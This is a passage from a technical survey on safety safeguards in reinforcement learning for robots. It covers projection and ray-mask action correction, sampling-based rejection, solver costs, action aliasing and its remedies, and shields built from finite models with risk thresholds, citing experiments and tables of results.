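|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Projection | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Ray mask | 9.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

With PPO and SAC, the safeguard acted only on the actions sent to the simulator, so those columns include no batch projections or differentiation. Safeguarding one action per step was enough to make training more than four times as slow.

The ray mask's formula is simple, but its inputs were slow to compute here. The pendulum's safe action set was defined only implicitly, by the condition that the next state must stay inside an invariant set, so its center was not known. Projection under that condition takes a single QP. The ray mask first needs a center, which Walter and colleagues find by fitting a large zonotope inside the safe action set, a conic program that takes more computation than the QP. It then needs a linear program to find where the ray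 leaves the set. Walter and colleagues also tried a center that is faster to compute, found by projecting the action, continuing straight through the set and taking the midpoint, but it led to worse policies on two of their three tasks. When the set comes with a known center, the ray mask needs only the linear program while projection still needs a QP, so the ray mask could well be faster.

These ratios would not carry over to a more complex robot. A pendulum simulator does very little work per step, so any safeguard adds a large percentage to the training time. If everything except the safeguard took ten times as long, the same projection would raise PPO's training time by about 35 percent instead of 350 percent. The software also affected the ratios. Walter and colleagues wrote their optimization problems in CVXPY, a general-purpose tool that translates each problem into a form a solver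 accepts. They note that CVXPY suits rapid prototyping but may be slower than a custom solver, and they point to CVXPYgen, a newer tool that generates C code for a specific problem.

### A ray mask for robot arms

On a robot arm that moves slowly enough to stop where it is, finding a suitable center for the ray mask takes no computation. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as a small change in the joint angles and uses the arm's current position as the center. The arm can then always stand still, and the mask shortens a proposed movement without changing its direction in joint space.

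The expensive part is finding the safe region around the current position, which has no simple formula because an obstacle's shape in joint space depends on the whole arm. X-Safe builds the region by sampling:

1. It starts from a box containing every movement the arm could make in one step.
2. It draws 1,024 random joint positions from the region, adds some around the current and proposed positions, and checks each for collisions in a simulator.
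3. If a statistical test finds few enough collisions, it accepts the region.
4. Otherwise it searches along the line to each colliding position for the last collision-free point, cuts the region off there with a flat boundary, and samples again, up to 12 times.

If no region passes, a backup policy moves the arm toward the center of the best region found so far. The method needs a collision checker and a description of the scene, but no hand-written barrier or training data.

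Beaudin and colleagues tested it on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move a can out of a cluttered bin. They compared it with RAIL, a safeguard that predicts the reachable positions of a simplified arm model and optimizes the correction.

| Safeguard | Task success | Time steps in collision | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | – |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
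| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

X-Safe intervenes more often because it slows the arm whenever there is little free space ahead, even if the proposed movement is safe. The backup policy acted in only 4 percent of steps, but replacing it with a controller that just stops the arm lowered the success rate to 44 percent because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

X-Safe is fast enough to run on a real robot arm. With an obstacle in the arm's usual path, the unprotected policy collided in all 25 runs and completed the task in 52 percent of them. With X-Safe, the arm never collided in 25 runs and completed the task in 44 percent of them, but successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54.

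The guarantee is probabilistic. With the published settings, there should be at most a 0.5 percent chance that more than 2 percent of an accepted region's volume is in collision. The formula that Beaudin and colleagues state, read with a natural logarithm, requires about 2,120 samples per test for this, roughly twice the 1,024 they list, so the actual confidence may be lower than 99.5 percent. The measured collision rate is reassuring, but it comes from a limited set of scenes.

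### The cost of projecting in every update

A ray map saves the most time when an algorithm must correct a batch of actions at each update. Kasaura and colleagues measured this in 2023 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. They timed the first 1,000 updates with batches of 1, 16 and 100 states and averaged the times over ten trials.

| Where the correction happens | Solver work per update | Runtime finding (2023) |
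|---|---|---|
| Projection in the environment, after the policy | None | Relatively low |
| Projection as the policy's last layer | One projection per state, plus its derivative | Too slow for the usual batch sizes |
| Frank-Wolfe updates | A projection and a further optimization per state | Considerable, and growing with the batch |
| α-projection or radial squashing as the last layer | A formula per state, once c is available | 140–150% overhead compared with the first row, using SAC |

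In the first row, the algorithm treats the projection as part of the robot's surroundings and learns from nominal actions only. Each control step still requires a projection, but updates do not. In the earlier example, this is the 2.8-hour case, and using projection as the policy's last layer is the 30-day case. The Frank-Wolfe method finds the safe action that lies farthest along the critic's slope and trains the policy toward it. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) reports that the Frank-Wolfe method took two to three times as long to train as the paper's own learned map, though plain projection was faster than both.

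The last-layer projection was so slow that Kasaura and colleagues left it out of their main locomotion comparison and tested it in a repeat of the experiments with batches of 16. On HalfCheetah, its reward was 7,053, compared with 7,245 for α-projection and 7,387 for radial squashing, so the extra computation brought no visible benefit. But the ray maps were not reliable on every task. On one version of an arm-reaching task, SAC with radial squashing scored −2.3, compared with 18.2 for SAC with projection in the environment. Kasaura and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

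Storing each interior point with its experience and reusing it in later updates saves time with α-projection. This works because the safe action set depends on the state and not on the policy. For the same reason, a designer could store the whole safe set if it is slow to build.

All of these constraints were short formulas, such as a cap on total motor power. The timings therefore do not include the time it takes to construct a control-invariant set, which the faster maps need as much as projection does.

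### Sampling until an action passes

Many policies output a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) uses this to avoid most of the optimization. Its method, ARAM, draws an action from the policy and checks whether it is in the safe set. If it is not, ARAM discards the action without executing it and draws another. Checking an action takes much less computation than searching for the nearest safe one. It also works when the safe set is nonconvex, so the robot at the pillar can pass on either side.

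If each drawn action is safe with probability q, finding a safe one takes 1/q draws on average. For an untrained policy, q may be very small. Brahmanage and colleagues found that only 3.93 percent of uniformly drawn actions, or about one in 25, met the constraint of a two-motor reaching task. The allowed actions in that task form a disk of radius √0.05 in a square with sides of length 2, so they cover π × 0.05/4 of the square. Adding motors makes safe draws rarer. If the safe set covers half the range of each of 20 motors, only about one uniform draw in a million is safe.

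In the cart's usual state, about 53 percent of its acceleration range is safe. After one step of coasting, which the safeguard permits, only accelerations from −1 to −0.941 are safe, or 2.9 percent of the range. At the exact limit of what the cart can recover from, full braking is the only safe action, and random draws from a continuous range will never hit it. Sampling is therefore least dependable where the safeguard matters most, so a projection or a backup policy has to take over after a set number of failures.

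To raise q, Hung and colleagues teach the policy to avoid rejected actions. In the training data, a rejected action leaves the robot in the same state and earns a penalty. They prove that this does not change which policy is best. If rewards are never negative, a policy that keeps proposing a rejected action is penalized forever, and it would do better to take any allowed action first. After training, 99 percent of proposals were valid on the one-legged Hopper and 78 percent on HalfCheetah.

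Hung and colleagues report that training with ARAM mostly used 2 to 5 orders of magnitude fewer QPs than the other methods they tested. The time savings in operation were much smaller. The table shows the average time per action in microseconds over one million evaluation steps. The projection methods are two variants from Kasaura and colleagues that project in the environment. One uses a deterministic policy and the other uses SAC.

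| Task | Projection, deterministic policy | Projection, SAC | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 71 | 303 | 45 |
| HalfCheetah | 212 | 254 | 57 |
| Hopper | 99 | 175 | 62 |
| HopperVel | 177 | 97 | 64 |

ARAM is fastest on every task, by a factor of 1.5 to 7. But even the slowest entry, 303 microseconds, is 1.5 percent of a 20 ms control step, so a single robot would not noticeably benefit from the speedup. The number of QPs does not fully explain the times. On Reacher, 93 percent of the SAC policy's proposals were already valid, compared with 25 percent for the deterministic policy, but SAC took four times as long. Differences between the implementations probably account for part of the gap.

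### Faster solvers

The same table supports projection as a safeguard for a single robot, as do Muraccioli and colleagues' hardware tests, which ran QPs on a robot arm and a humanoid. Projection is harder to use in training, but recent solvers have cut much of the computation time.

With only a few constraints, a program can skip the iterative solver. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) uses an explicit solution instead. In a test with an agent moving among circular obstacles, training iterations took considerably less time on average than with OSQP, a widely used QP solver. An earlier method used only one barrier constraint because running a solver during training was impractical.

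When a solver is necessary, it can solve a whole batch of QPs at once. Song and colleagues keep all the data on the GPU and solve up to 16,384 QPs together, stopping each one when it is accurate enough. They timed the solver while tuning the controller of a simulated quadrotor, with each QP representing a 20-step plan. A batch of 256 plans took about 23 ms. If each update in the 50 Hz example took that long instead of 256 ms, the 30 days would shrink to less than three. A one-step projection is also a far smaller problem than a 20-step plan.

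A CPU can be faster than a GPU for smaller batches. HPIPM, an established solver, took about 20 ms on eight CPU cores for the same 256 plans, and the GPU solver was faster only in batches of 1,024. A CPU is therefore the natural choice for a single robot that needs one answer per step.

Differentiation turned out to be a minor cost in these tests. At the solution, the QP's optimality conditions form a system of equations F(θ, ω) = 0, where θ is the problem data, including the nominal action, and ω the solution. Differentiating the system gives

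dω/dθ = −(∂F/∂ω)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

The program therefore has to solve one more linear system, of the same kind the solver already handled in each iteration. In the quadrotor test with Song and colleagues' solver, this extra step took only 5 to 6 percent of the training time, while finding the solutions took 60 to 92 percent.

*End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that training through CVXPY Layers, the differentiable version of CVXPY, did not converge on a quadcopter task until the researchers relaxed the constraints. Their alternative avoids the linear system by differentiating only the solver's last iteration. It had the shortest training time in every test.

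A projection has more structure than a general QP, and *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses that structure to compute it faster. It writes the constraints as the overlap of two simple sets, a flat surface and a box, and projects onto them alternately. Each projection has a formula, and the sequence approaches the nearest point in the overlap. On a problem with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, training with a general differentiable solver took about 14 hours for 12 passes through the data. Πnet made 50 passes in a small fraction of that time and gave better solutions. Πnet requires convex constraints, and this benchmark came from optimization research, not robotics.

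A solver must be reliable as well as fast. QPAX, another GPU solver, failed to converge on 215 of 16,384 problems (1.3 percent) for a humanoid with hands, even though Song and colleagues had given it a looser accuracy target than the others. A safeguard running at 50 Hz with that failure rate would lack a valid answer about once every 1.5 seconds. Fixing the number of repetitions, as Πnet does, makes the computing time predictable but leaves a small error. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fixes the number, and trains the problem's parameters so that few repetitions are enough.

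A designer can allow for the error by tightening the constraint. If the solver may exceed the limit on the cart's stopping point by up to 0.001, the safeguard can require a stopping point of at most 0.999, which lowers the greatest permitted acceleration from 0.0525 to 0.042. But if the solver then errs by the full 0.001, the cart's stopping point will be exactly 1. At the next step, no action will meet the stricter limit, although full braking will still keep the cart safe, so the safeguard must be able to brake without waiting for the solver.

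## How projection affects what the robot learns

Projection keeps the robot safe whatever the policy proposes, but it changes the experience the policy learns from. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the robot executes a corrected one instead, so the learning algorithm receives only the outcome of the corrected action. Some algorithms therefore learn more slowly, and in certain states they get no learning signal.

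### Action aliasing

If a robot has two motors and its safe actions satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, the nominal action (1, 1) exceeds the bound by 1. Projection subtracts 0.5 from each component, so the robot executes (0.5, 0.5). The nominal action (2, 2) exceeds the bound by 3, so projection subtracts 1.5 from each component and the robot again executes (0.5, 0.5). The robot moves the same way and earns the same reward in both cases, although (2, 2) is three times as far outside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues call this effect action aliasing.

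Most algorithms improve a policy in small steps, so what counts is how the executed action responds to a small change in the nominal one. For an unsafe nominal action n, the projection here is

a₁ = (n₁ − n₂ + 1)/2, a₂ = (n₂ − n₁ + 1)/2.

The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Its rank is 1, so only one independent direction of change in the policy's output affects the executed action. If the policy raises one component and lowers the other by the same amount, the executed action changes in the same way. If it raises or lowers both equally, which is the direction of the correction, the executed action does not change.

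Gros and colleagues derive that, for a safe set with flat sides, the Jacobian is NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along all binding constraints. In the example, N is (1, −1)/√2. Each independent binding constraint removes one direction in which changing the nominal action changes the executed action, so a robot with few motors can lose all of them. The cart has only one motor, and in its usual state every nominal acceleration above 0.0525 gives the same executed action. A robot with two motors loses both directions at a corner of the safe set. With the earlier constraints a₂ ≤ 0 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0, for example, every nominal action with 0 ≤ n₁ ≤ n₂ projects to (0, 0).

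How much aliasing reduces the return depends on where the best action lies. Suppose that, under the constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, the return falls with the squared distance from (0.7, 0.1), which is safe. A policy that starts at (1, 1) can move parallel to the constraint boundary to the nominal action (1.3, 0.7), which projects to (0.8, 0.2). To improve further, it would have to lower both components equally, but the projection passes no gradient in that direction, so the robot stays at (0.8, 0.2). If the best action were instead (0.9, 0.3), just outside the safe set, (0.8, 0.2) would be the best safe choice and aliasing would not reduce the return.

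### Projection in the environment or in the policy

There are two consistent ways to train with a projection. In the environment design, the algorithm treats the projection as part of the robot's surroundings. It stores the nominal action, and the critic estimates the return that follows when the policy proposes that action. The algorithm needs no changes, so it keeps any theoretical guarantees it had.

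In the policy-layer design, the projection is the last layer of the policy. The algorithm stores the executed action, and the critic estimates returns for safe actions only. With a deterministic policy, one that always proposes the same action in a given state, the update follows the chain rule:

slope of the critic × Jacobian of the projection × slope of the policy.

In principle this tells the policy exactly how the safeguard will alter its proposal.

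Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values. In both designs, the policy proposes an action, the projection corrects it, and the robot moves and earns a reward. The designs differ only in whether the correction is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Any policy therefore earns the same return in both, and neither design rules out a safe policy that the other allows.

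The designs are also identical in practice for one group of algorithms, which includes advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C uses a stochastic policy, which draws its actions at random, and a critic that estimates only the value of states. Projection puts many of the executed actions exactly on the boundary of the safe set, so they have no ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues show that the algorithm can instead combine the probability of the nominal action with the value of the executed one and get an unbiased gradient. Both designs then compute their A2C updates from the same states, rewards and probabilities. Markgraf and colleagues prove that if the two designs start with the same parameters, they have the same parameters after every update.

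With deterministic policies, aliasing appears in a different place in each design. In the environment design, an accurate critic must assign the same value to (1, 1), (2, 2) and every other nominal action that projects to (0.5, 0.5), so its slope in the direction of the correction is zero. In the policy-layer design, the critic may slope correctly toward better actions inside the set, but the rank-deficient Jacobian cancels that part of the slope.

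The environment design has a practical advantage because its critic is flat only if it is accurate. A neural network that approximates the values imperfectly may keep some slope across the boundary. In the policy layer, the projection's Jacobian blocks the same directions however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm in the policy layer.

A third combination incorrectly mixes the two designs by training the critic on executed actions but updating the policy as though there were no projection. The critic then has no data on unsafe actions, yet the policy update uses the critic's gradient there. Gros and colleagues show that leaving out the projection's Jacobian generally biases the policy gradient. Kasaura and colleagues measured the effect because earlier papers had used this version as a baseline. On the reaching task with the disk-shaped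 constraint, its average reward was −4.65, compared with 17.81 for the environment design. On HalfCheetah with a power limit, the averages were 6,062 and 8,255, respectively.

### Charging the policy for corrections

The usual remedy in the environment design is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

w‖n − a‖²,

where n is the nominal action, a the executed action and w a weight. The squared correction is 0.5 for (1, 1) and 4.5 for (2, 2), so the critic is no longer flat and slopes back toward the safe set. The penalty also enters the return, so it discourages actions that lead to states where the safeguard will have to intervene later.

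*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that penalizing the squared size of the correction gave the best results among the penalties tried, and its tests on a real quadrotor support proportional penalties. Other papers use a fixed penalty for each intervention, which is the same for (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the critic's estimate stays flat everywhere outside the boundary. Either kind of penalty only encourages safety, so the projection still has to enforce it during training.

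A policy explores with random noise, which can incur large penalties for unsafe proposals near the safety boundary. A large penalty weight can therefore push the policy away from good actions there or outweigh the task reward. In theory the penalty need not reduce return, because the best safe policy can propose its safe actions directly and avoid the penalty.

A reward penalty does not solve the problem in the policy layer, because the gradient still has to pass through the Jacobian. Designers can instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. At the nominal action (1.3, 0.7), this term pulls both components down equally, as required. The pull weakens as the action nears the safe set and disappears at the boundary. In the illustrations by Markgraf and colleagues, the policy therefore stops there, even when the best action is farther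 inside. The term also reflects only the present correction, not later ones that the action may cause.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic to address both shortcomings. This second critic estimates the total of present and future penalties for a nominal action. Its training target is

w‖n − a‖² + γ × its own estimate for the next step.

The policy learns from two signals. One comes from the task critic and passes through the projection. The other moves the policy toward nominal actions with lower estimated penalties and does not pass through the projection's Jacobian. Because this second signal includes future corrections, it can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

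*SAGE* (2026), a more recent method designed for robots that work alongside people, softens the projection during training by replacing the hard constraint with a penalty on the squared violation, weighted by κ. In the two-motor example with κ = 9, the softened projection moves each unsafe proposal nine tenths of the way to the safe set. It sends (1, 1) to (0.55, 0.55) and (2, 2) to (0.65, 0.65), so the two proposals remain distinguishable, and a tenth of the gradient that a hard projection would block gets through. The softened actions are still slightly unsafe, so *SAGE* uses them only to form proposals during training.

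### How the two designs performed

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- balancing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane
- steering a point robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of them directly in the way
- running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the rooms comfortable

They trained each version seven times and evaluated each trained policy on ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms' settings without a safeguard and reused those settings throughout. They also tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows average returns for TD3, a standard algorithm with a deterministic policy, using the best weight for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

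| Version | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, plain | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy layer, plain | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy layer, extra loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy layer, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the policy layer was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of its runs did not converge. This agrees with the theory. Markgraf and colleagues found in statistical tests that at least one version with a remedy always matched or beat the environment design with a penalty. The penalty critic did better where safe actions are mostly also good for the task, as in balancing. In the navigation task, the extra loss did better because the best safe action usually lies on the boundary,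 where this loss has no disadvantage.

The differences are less certain than they look from the averages. Standard deviations ranged from about 5 to 23, and choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results favors every version that has a weight. The policy layer took roughly 4 to 12 times as long to train.

The weight has a large effect in the environment design. On the pendulum, raising it from 0.1 to 2 worsened the return from −13.2 to −45.5. On the building task, with a weight of 1, the policy learned to avoid interventions by doing the task less well. The average number of interventions per test episode fell from 17 to zero, and the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

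A2C gave the same results in both plain designs, as expected from the proof. On the pendulum its return was −177, with about 170 interventions per episode, so a stochastic policy can also get stuck outside the safe set. A reward penalty improved the return to −24.6 at the best weight but only to −156.4 at the worst. Applying the extra loss to the policy's average proposal gave about −7 to −8 at every weight. On the navigation task, plain A2C had a return of −19.5, better than any version of TD3, and every remedy made A2C worse.

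Kasaura and colleagues had already recommended the environment design as a starting point, with or without a penalty. In their 2023 benchmark, it performed about as well as specialized algorithms, and SAC in this design ranked among the top three methods under most conditions. Their penalty did not always help either, and in one version of the reaching task it lowered SAC's average reward from 18.8 to 15.8. For a new task, the policy layer would be hard to justify without first trying the simpler design.

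### Learning through a differentiable simulator

Walter and colleagues studied a case that requires the policy layer. SHAC differentiates through the simulator, so its gradients have to pass through the safeguard to reach the policy. They trained PPO and SAC with the safeguard in the environment. The table shows average returns on their quadrotor balancing task, over ten runs each.

| Safeguard during training | SHAC | SAC | PPO |
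|---|---|---|---|
| None | −157 | −1,046 | −1,710 |
| Projection | −333 | −338 | −402 |
| Ray mask | −251 | −377 | −379 |

Projection made SHAC's return twice as bad but greatly improved the other two algorithms' returns. Walter and colleagues attribute PPO's improvement to the close link between safety and reward in balancing, where the safeguard guides exploration toward useful states. SHAC already balanced the quadrotor without the safeguard, so it had little to gain from this guidance, and it lost gradient information. Aliasing does the most harm when the best action is inside the safe set, as it usually is in this task.

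The ray mask harmed learning less because it keeps different proposals on the same ray distinct. Its Jacobian has full rank wherever the mask is differentiable, but the gradient along the ray can still be weak. For example, if the safe set and the full set of motor commands are balls with the same center, and the safe ball has a fifth of the radius, the linear mask passes on a fifth of the gradient along the ray.

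With regularization, another name for the extra policy loss, SHAC with projection performed about as well as it did in training without a safeguard. A hyperbolic ray mask with the same term performed best on the quadrotor. Walter and colleagues also tried ignoring the ray mask's Jacobian and passing the gradient through unchanged. This also matched training without a safeguard on the quadrotor, but 10 to 20 percent of runs on each task failed to converge. The unchanged gradient points in the wrong direction when the action with the highest reward is unsafe.

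On the pendulum, where a correction removes the whole gradient, two of ten SHAC runs with plain projection got stuck, compared with one without a safeguard. Regularization reduced the number to one, and Walter and colleagues suspect their regularization weight was too small. The runs that converged all reached about −8, an average that excludes the stuck runs.

SAC's results with projection vary between studies. On the pendulum, its return fell from −14 without a safeguard to −1,083 with projection, and its critic diverged. Walter and colleagues attribute this to SAC's reliance on the probability of the chosen action, which no longer describes what the robot does. Yet Kasaura and colleagues got some of their best results from SAC in the same design. Different constraints may partly explain this. Theirs were mostly simple limits on torque or power, whereas the pendulum's safeguard had to keep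 it inside an invariant set.

### When a safeguard costs no achievable return

All of these experiments measure what particular algorithms reached in limited training. Oh and colleagues asked whether the safeguard lowers the best return that any training could reach. They prove that it does not, under these conditions:

- The safeguard is perfect, which means that it always executes an action from the safe action set of the largest safe control-invariant set.
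- It is also least restrictive, so it leaves every action in that set unchanged.
- Every training episode starts in a recoverable state.
- The robot's dynamics, the rewards and the safeguard do not change over time, rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less.

If a policy trained in the environment design achieves a return within ε of the best possible there, then that policy with the same safeguard also achieves a return within ε of the best achievable by any policy that never violates safety. The task policy needs no information about the safeguard.

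The proof compares the best choice in each state. With the safeguard, the policy can propose any action, but the robot executes only safe ones. Every safe action remains available because the safeguard doesn't change safe proposals. The highest value over all proposals therefore equals the highest value over all safe actions. Since this holds in every state, the problem with the safeguard and the problem restricted to safe actions satisfy the same equation for the optimal values. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so the two problems have the same optimal values.

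Exact projection onto the full safe action set meets the definition. The main step of the proof requires only that the safeguard can output every action in this set, so it also works for the linear ray mask, even though that mask changes actions that are already safe.

Real safeguards usually fail the condition that they use the largest invariant set. With a smaller set, the same argument shows only that training can reach the best policy inside that set. For a cart confined to its states of rest, that policy is to stand still. The robot that may pass the pillar only on the left cannot collect the reward from the route on the right.

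The theorem is consistent with the stalled policies above because it does not ensure that an algorithm will find a near-optimal policy. Under the theorem, an algorithm with a convergence guarantee keeps that guarantee when the safeguard is added, provided the guarantee's other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. Deep networks that follow local gradients often have no such guarantee. The theorem also does not cover the policy stuck at (0.8, 0.2), because that policy is not near-optimal in the safeguarded environment.

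Oh and colleagues also trained SAC to drive a simulated car in two tasks, with five runs per method. One safeguard accepted a proposal only if a simulation showed that a learned backup policy could still stop the car safely afterwards. It allowed no violations in training, and final returns matched or exceeded those of SAC without a safeguard. Training also converged sooner in the task where the car had to circle quickly near a wall. These safeguards approximated the perfect one and overrode unsafe actions instead of projecting them. An override causes even stronger aliasing than projection because it maps all unsafe proposals in a state to the same backup action, yet SAC still learned well.

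### Adding the safeguard after training

The result of Oh and colleagues holds only if the safeguard is present during training. A designer could instead train in a simulator without one and add projection before deployment. This avoids aliasing, but when the best action is unsafe, projection replaces it with the nearest safe action, which is not necessarily the best safe one.

Suppose again that a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, and that the return is −(a₁ − 1)² − 9(a₂ − 1)², so errors in the second motor lower the return more. Unrestricted training finds (1, 1). Projection turns this into (0.5, 0.5), with a return of −2.5, but the safe action (0.1, 0.9) earns −0.9. A policy that trains with the projection can find the better action, because projection preserves changes that lower a₁ and raise a₂ by the same amount.

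Q-learning has no separate policy and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Gros and colleagues recommend restricting that choice to safe actions instead of projecting the chosen action afterward. For policies trained by gradients, they recommend including the projection in the gradient.

The loss can be larger over many steps. Walter and colleagues warn that a policy trained without restrictions may rely on unsafe states and never learn a safe alternative. If its usual route passes through a region the safeguard blocks, the robot may drive to the edge and fail there. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies that did not account for the safeguard kept triggering it, so the robot oscillated between the proposed and corrected actions.

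*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows how a policy can adapt to a safeguard that is present from the start of training. The policy chose the curvature of a drifting car's path, and a predictive safeguard adjusted that curvature. At first the adjustments were large, and episodes still ended early because the car strayed too far from its path. Later the policy proposed smoother curves that needed little correction. Training converged faster with the safeguard than without it, and the policy earned higher average rewards.

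A policy trained with a safeguard may also depend on it. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, a quadrotor policy trained with TD3 in the environment design, without a reward penalty, still needed about 194 corrections per test episode. The strongest penalty reduced this to 46. If the safeguard were removed after training, the actions it would have corrected would go straight to the motors.

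## Shields that block or replace unsafe actions

A shield only needs a yes-or-no answer about whether each action it considers is safe, whereas a projection safeguard needs a description of the whole safe action set that a solver can search. If the robot has finitely many states and actions, a program can compute all of the shield's answers before training starts. If the states or actions are continuous, the shield can instead simulate what would follow from the proposed action.

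### Building a shield for a finite model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted an older idea from software verification, in which a separate component enforces rules on a running system, to reinforcement learning. To see how a program builds such a component, suppose a cart moves along a row of squares that ends at a wall, at 0 to 3 squares per step. In each step the cart brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or 1, and then moves at the new speed.

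1. The designer writes the safety rule, which here is that the cart never hits the wall.
2. The program rules out every pair of state and action that breaks the rule at once. With no squares left and a speed of 2, even braking moves the cart one square, so no action remains and the state is unrecoverable. The same is true at speed 3 with no squares or one square left.
3. The program rules out every pair that leads to an unrecoverable state, and repeats this until nothing changes. At speed 3 with two squares left, braking leads to speed 2 with none left, so this state is unrecoverable too. The next pass finds no others.
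4. The program stores the remaining pairs in a table.

For a cart at speed 2, the table contains these answers.

| Squares left | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 or 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 to 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 or more | yes | yes | yes |

The states that keep at least one action form the largest safe control-invariant set of the model. During training, the shield only has to look up the current state.

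Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". This logic can express rules that depend on the past, such as a rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The program translates the rule into an automaton, a machine whose state records the history the rule depends on, here how long the valve has been open. The table needs an entry for every combination of robot state and automaton state.

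A real cart has continuous position and velocity, so the designer has to divide its states into a finite number of cells. The same action can lead from one cell to several others, depending on where in the cell the cart is. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a game against an opponent who picks the outcome. The shield allows an action only if the cart can stay safe whatever the opponent picks. The guarantee holds for the real cart if the finite model includes everything the cart can do.

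The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 squares, 4 speeds and 3 actions, the cart's table needs 1,200 entries. An arm with seven joints, each with 100 positions and 4 speeds, has about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ states. A designer can leave out variables that do not affect the safety rule, but nearly all of an arm's joints affect it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) acknowledge in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that their software lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces.

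### Masking before the choice, replacing after it

A shield can apply the table before or after the policy chooses an action. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the choice. Suppose the cart is at speed 2 with four squares left, and its policy assigns probabilities of 0.2 to braking, 0.3 to keeping its speed and 0.5 to accelerating. The mask removes accelerating and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6.

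With replacement, the policy can choose any action, and the shield substitutes another if the choice fails the safety check. The substitute can be a fixed action such as braking, a random safe action, or the safe action with the highest estimated value. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the policy can also rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that passes.

Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. In Q-learning, the mask must also apply to the next state when the algorithm updates its estimates, as Krasowski and colleagues explain. Otherwise the estimates include returns from actions the robot can never take. Replacement works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that it can bias the learning signal. Replacement can also cause action aliasing.

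*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that policies trained with masking outperformed policies whose actions the shield replaced, in tests that included a bouncing ball, a cruise control system and an oil pump. It also tested penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 per violation in place of a shield. Larger penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it.

### Thresholds on risk

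When outcomes are random, the table above can be far too strict. If a robot on a slippery floor has even a tiny chance of sliding into a hazard from almost anywhere, the shield blocks almost everything. A probabilistic shield instead calculates a risk for each action and compares it with a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′),

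where P is the probability of reaching s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from there. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most δ. If no action qualifies, it allows those with the lowest risk.

Their software, TempestPy, calculates these risks once before training and supplies the mask at every step. Pranger and Könighofer tested it in two grid worlds based on MiniGrid, a set of simple learning environments. In the first, a robot had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. On these tiles, it slid sideways with probability 0.1. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. They trained policies with δ = 0.01, with δ = 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged the results for each over five runs.

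Both shields kept the robot away from the lava, at a distance that depended on the threshold. The shielded policies reached high rewards early, with few violations. Without a shield, the policy eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In the second grid world, the robot had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and the shield assumed that the opponent would always make the worst move for the robot. With δ = 0, the shielded policy quickly learned to reach the goal, while the policy without a shield never learned to evade the opponent.

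A threshold above zero permits the few violations in the lava world, and it does not limit how many can occur over a whole run. The risk formula assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but the policy may take another risk at the next step. Suppose a shortcut past the lava has a risk of 0.01, and the robot is safe once it gets through. A shield with δ = 0.01 allows the shortcut every time, so over 100 shortcuts the robot has a 63 percent chance of falling in at least once. If the risk and δ are both 0.001, the chance is still 9.5 percent. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the chosen threshold, but this is true of a whole run only when δ = 0.

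### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A natural fix is to limit the total probability of a violation. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

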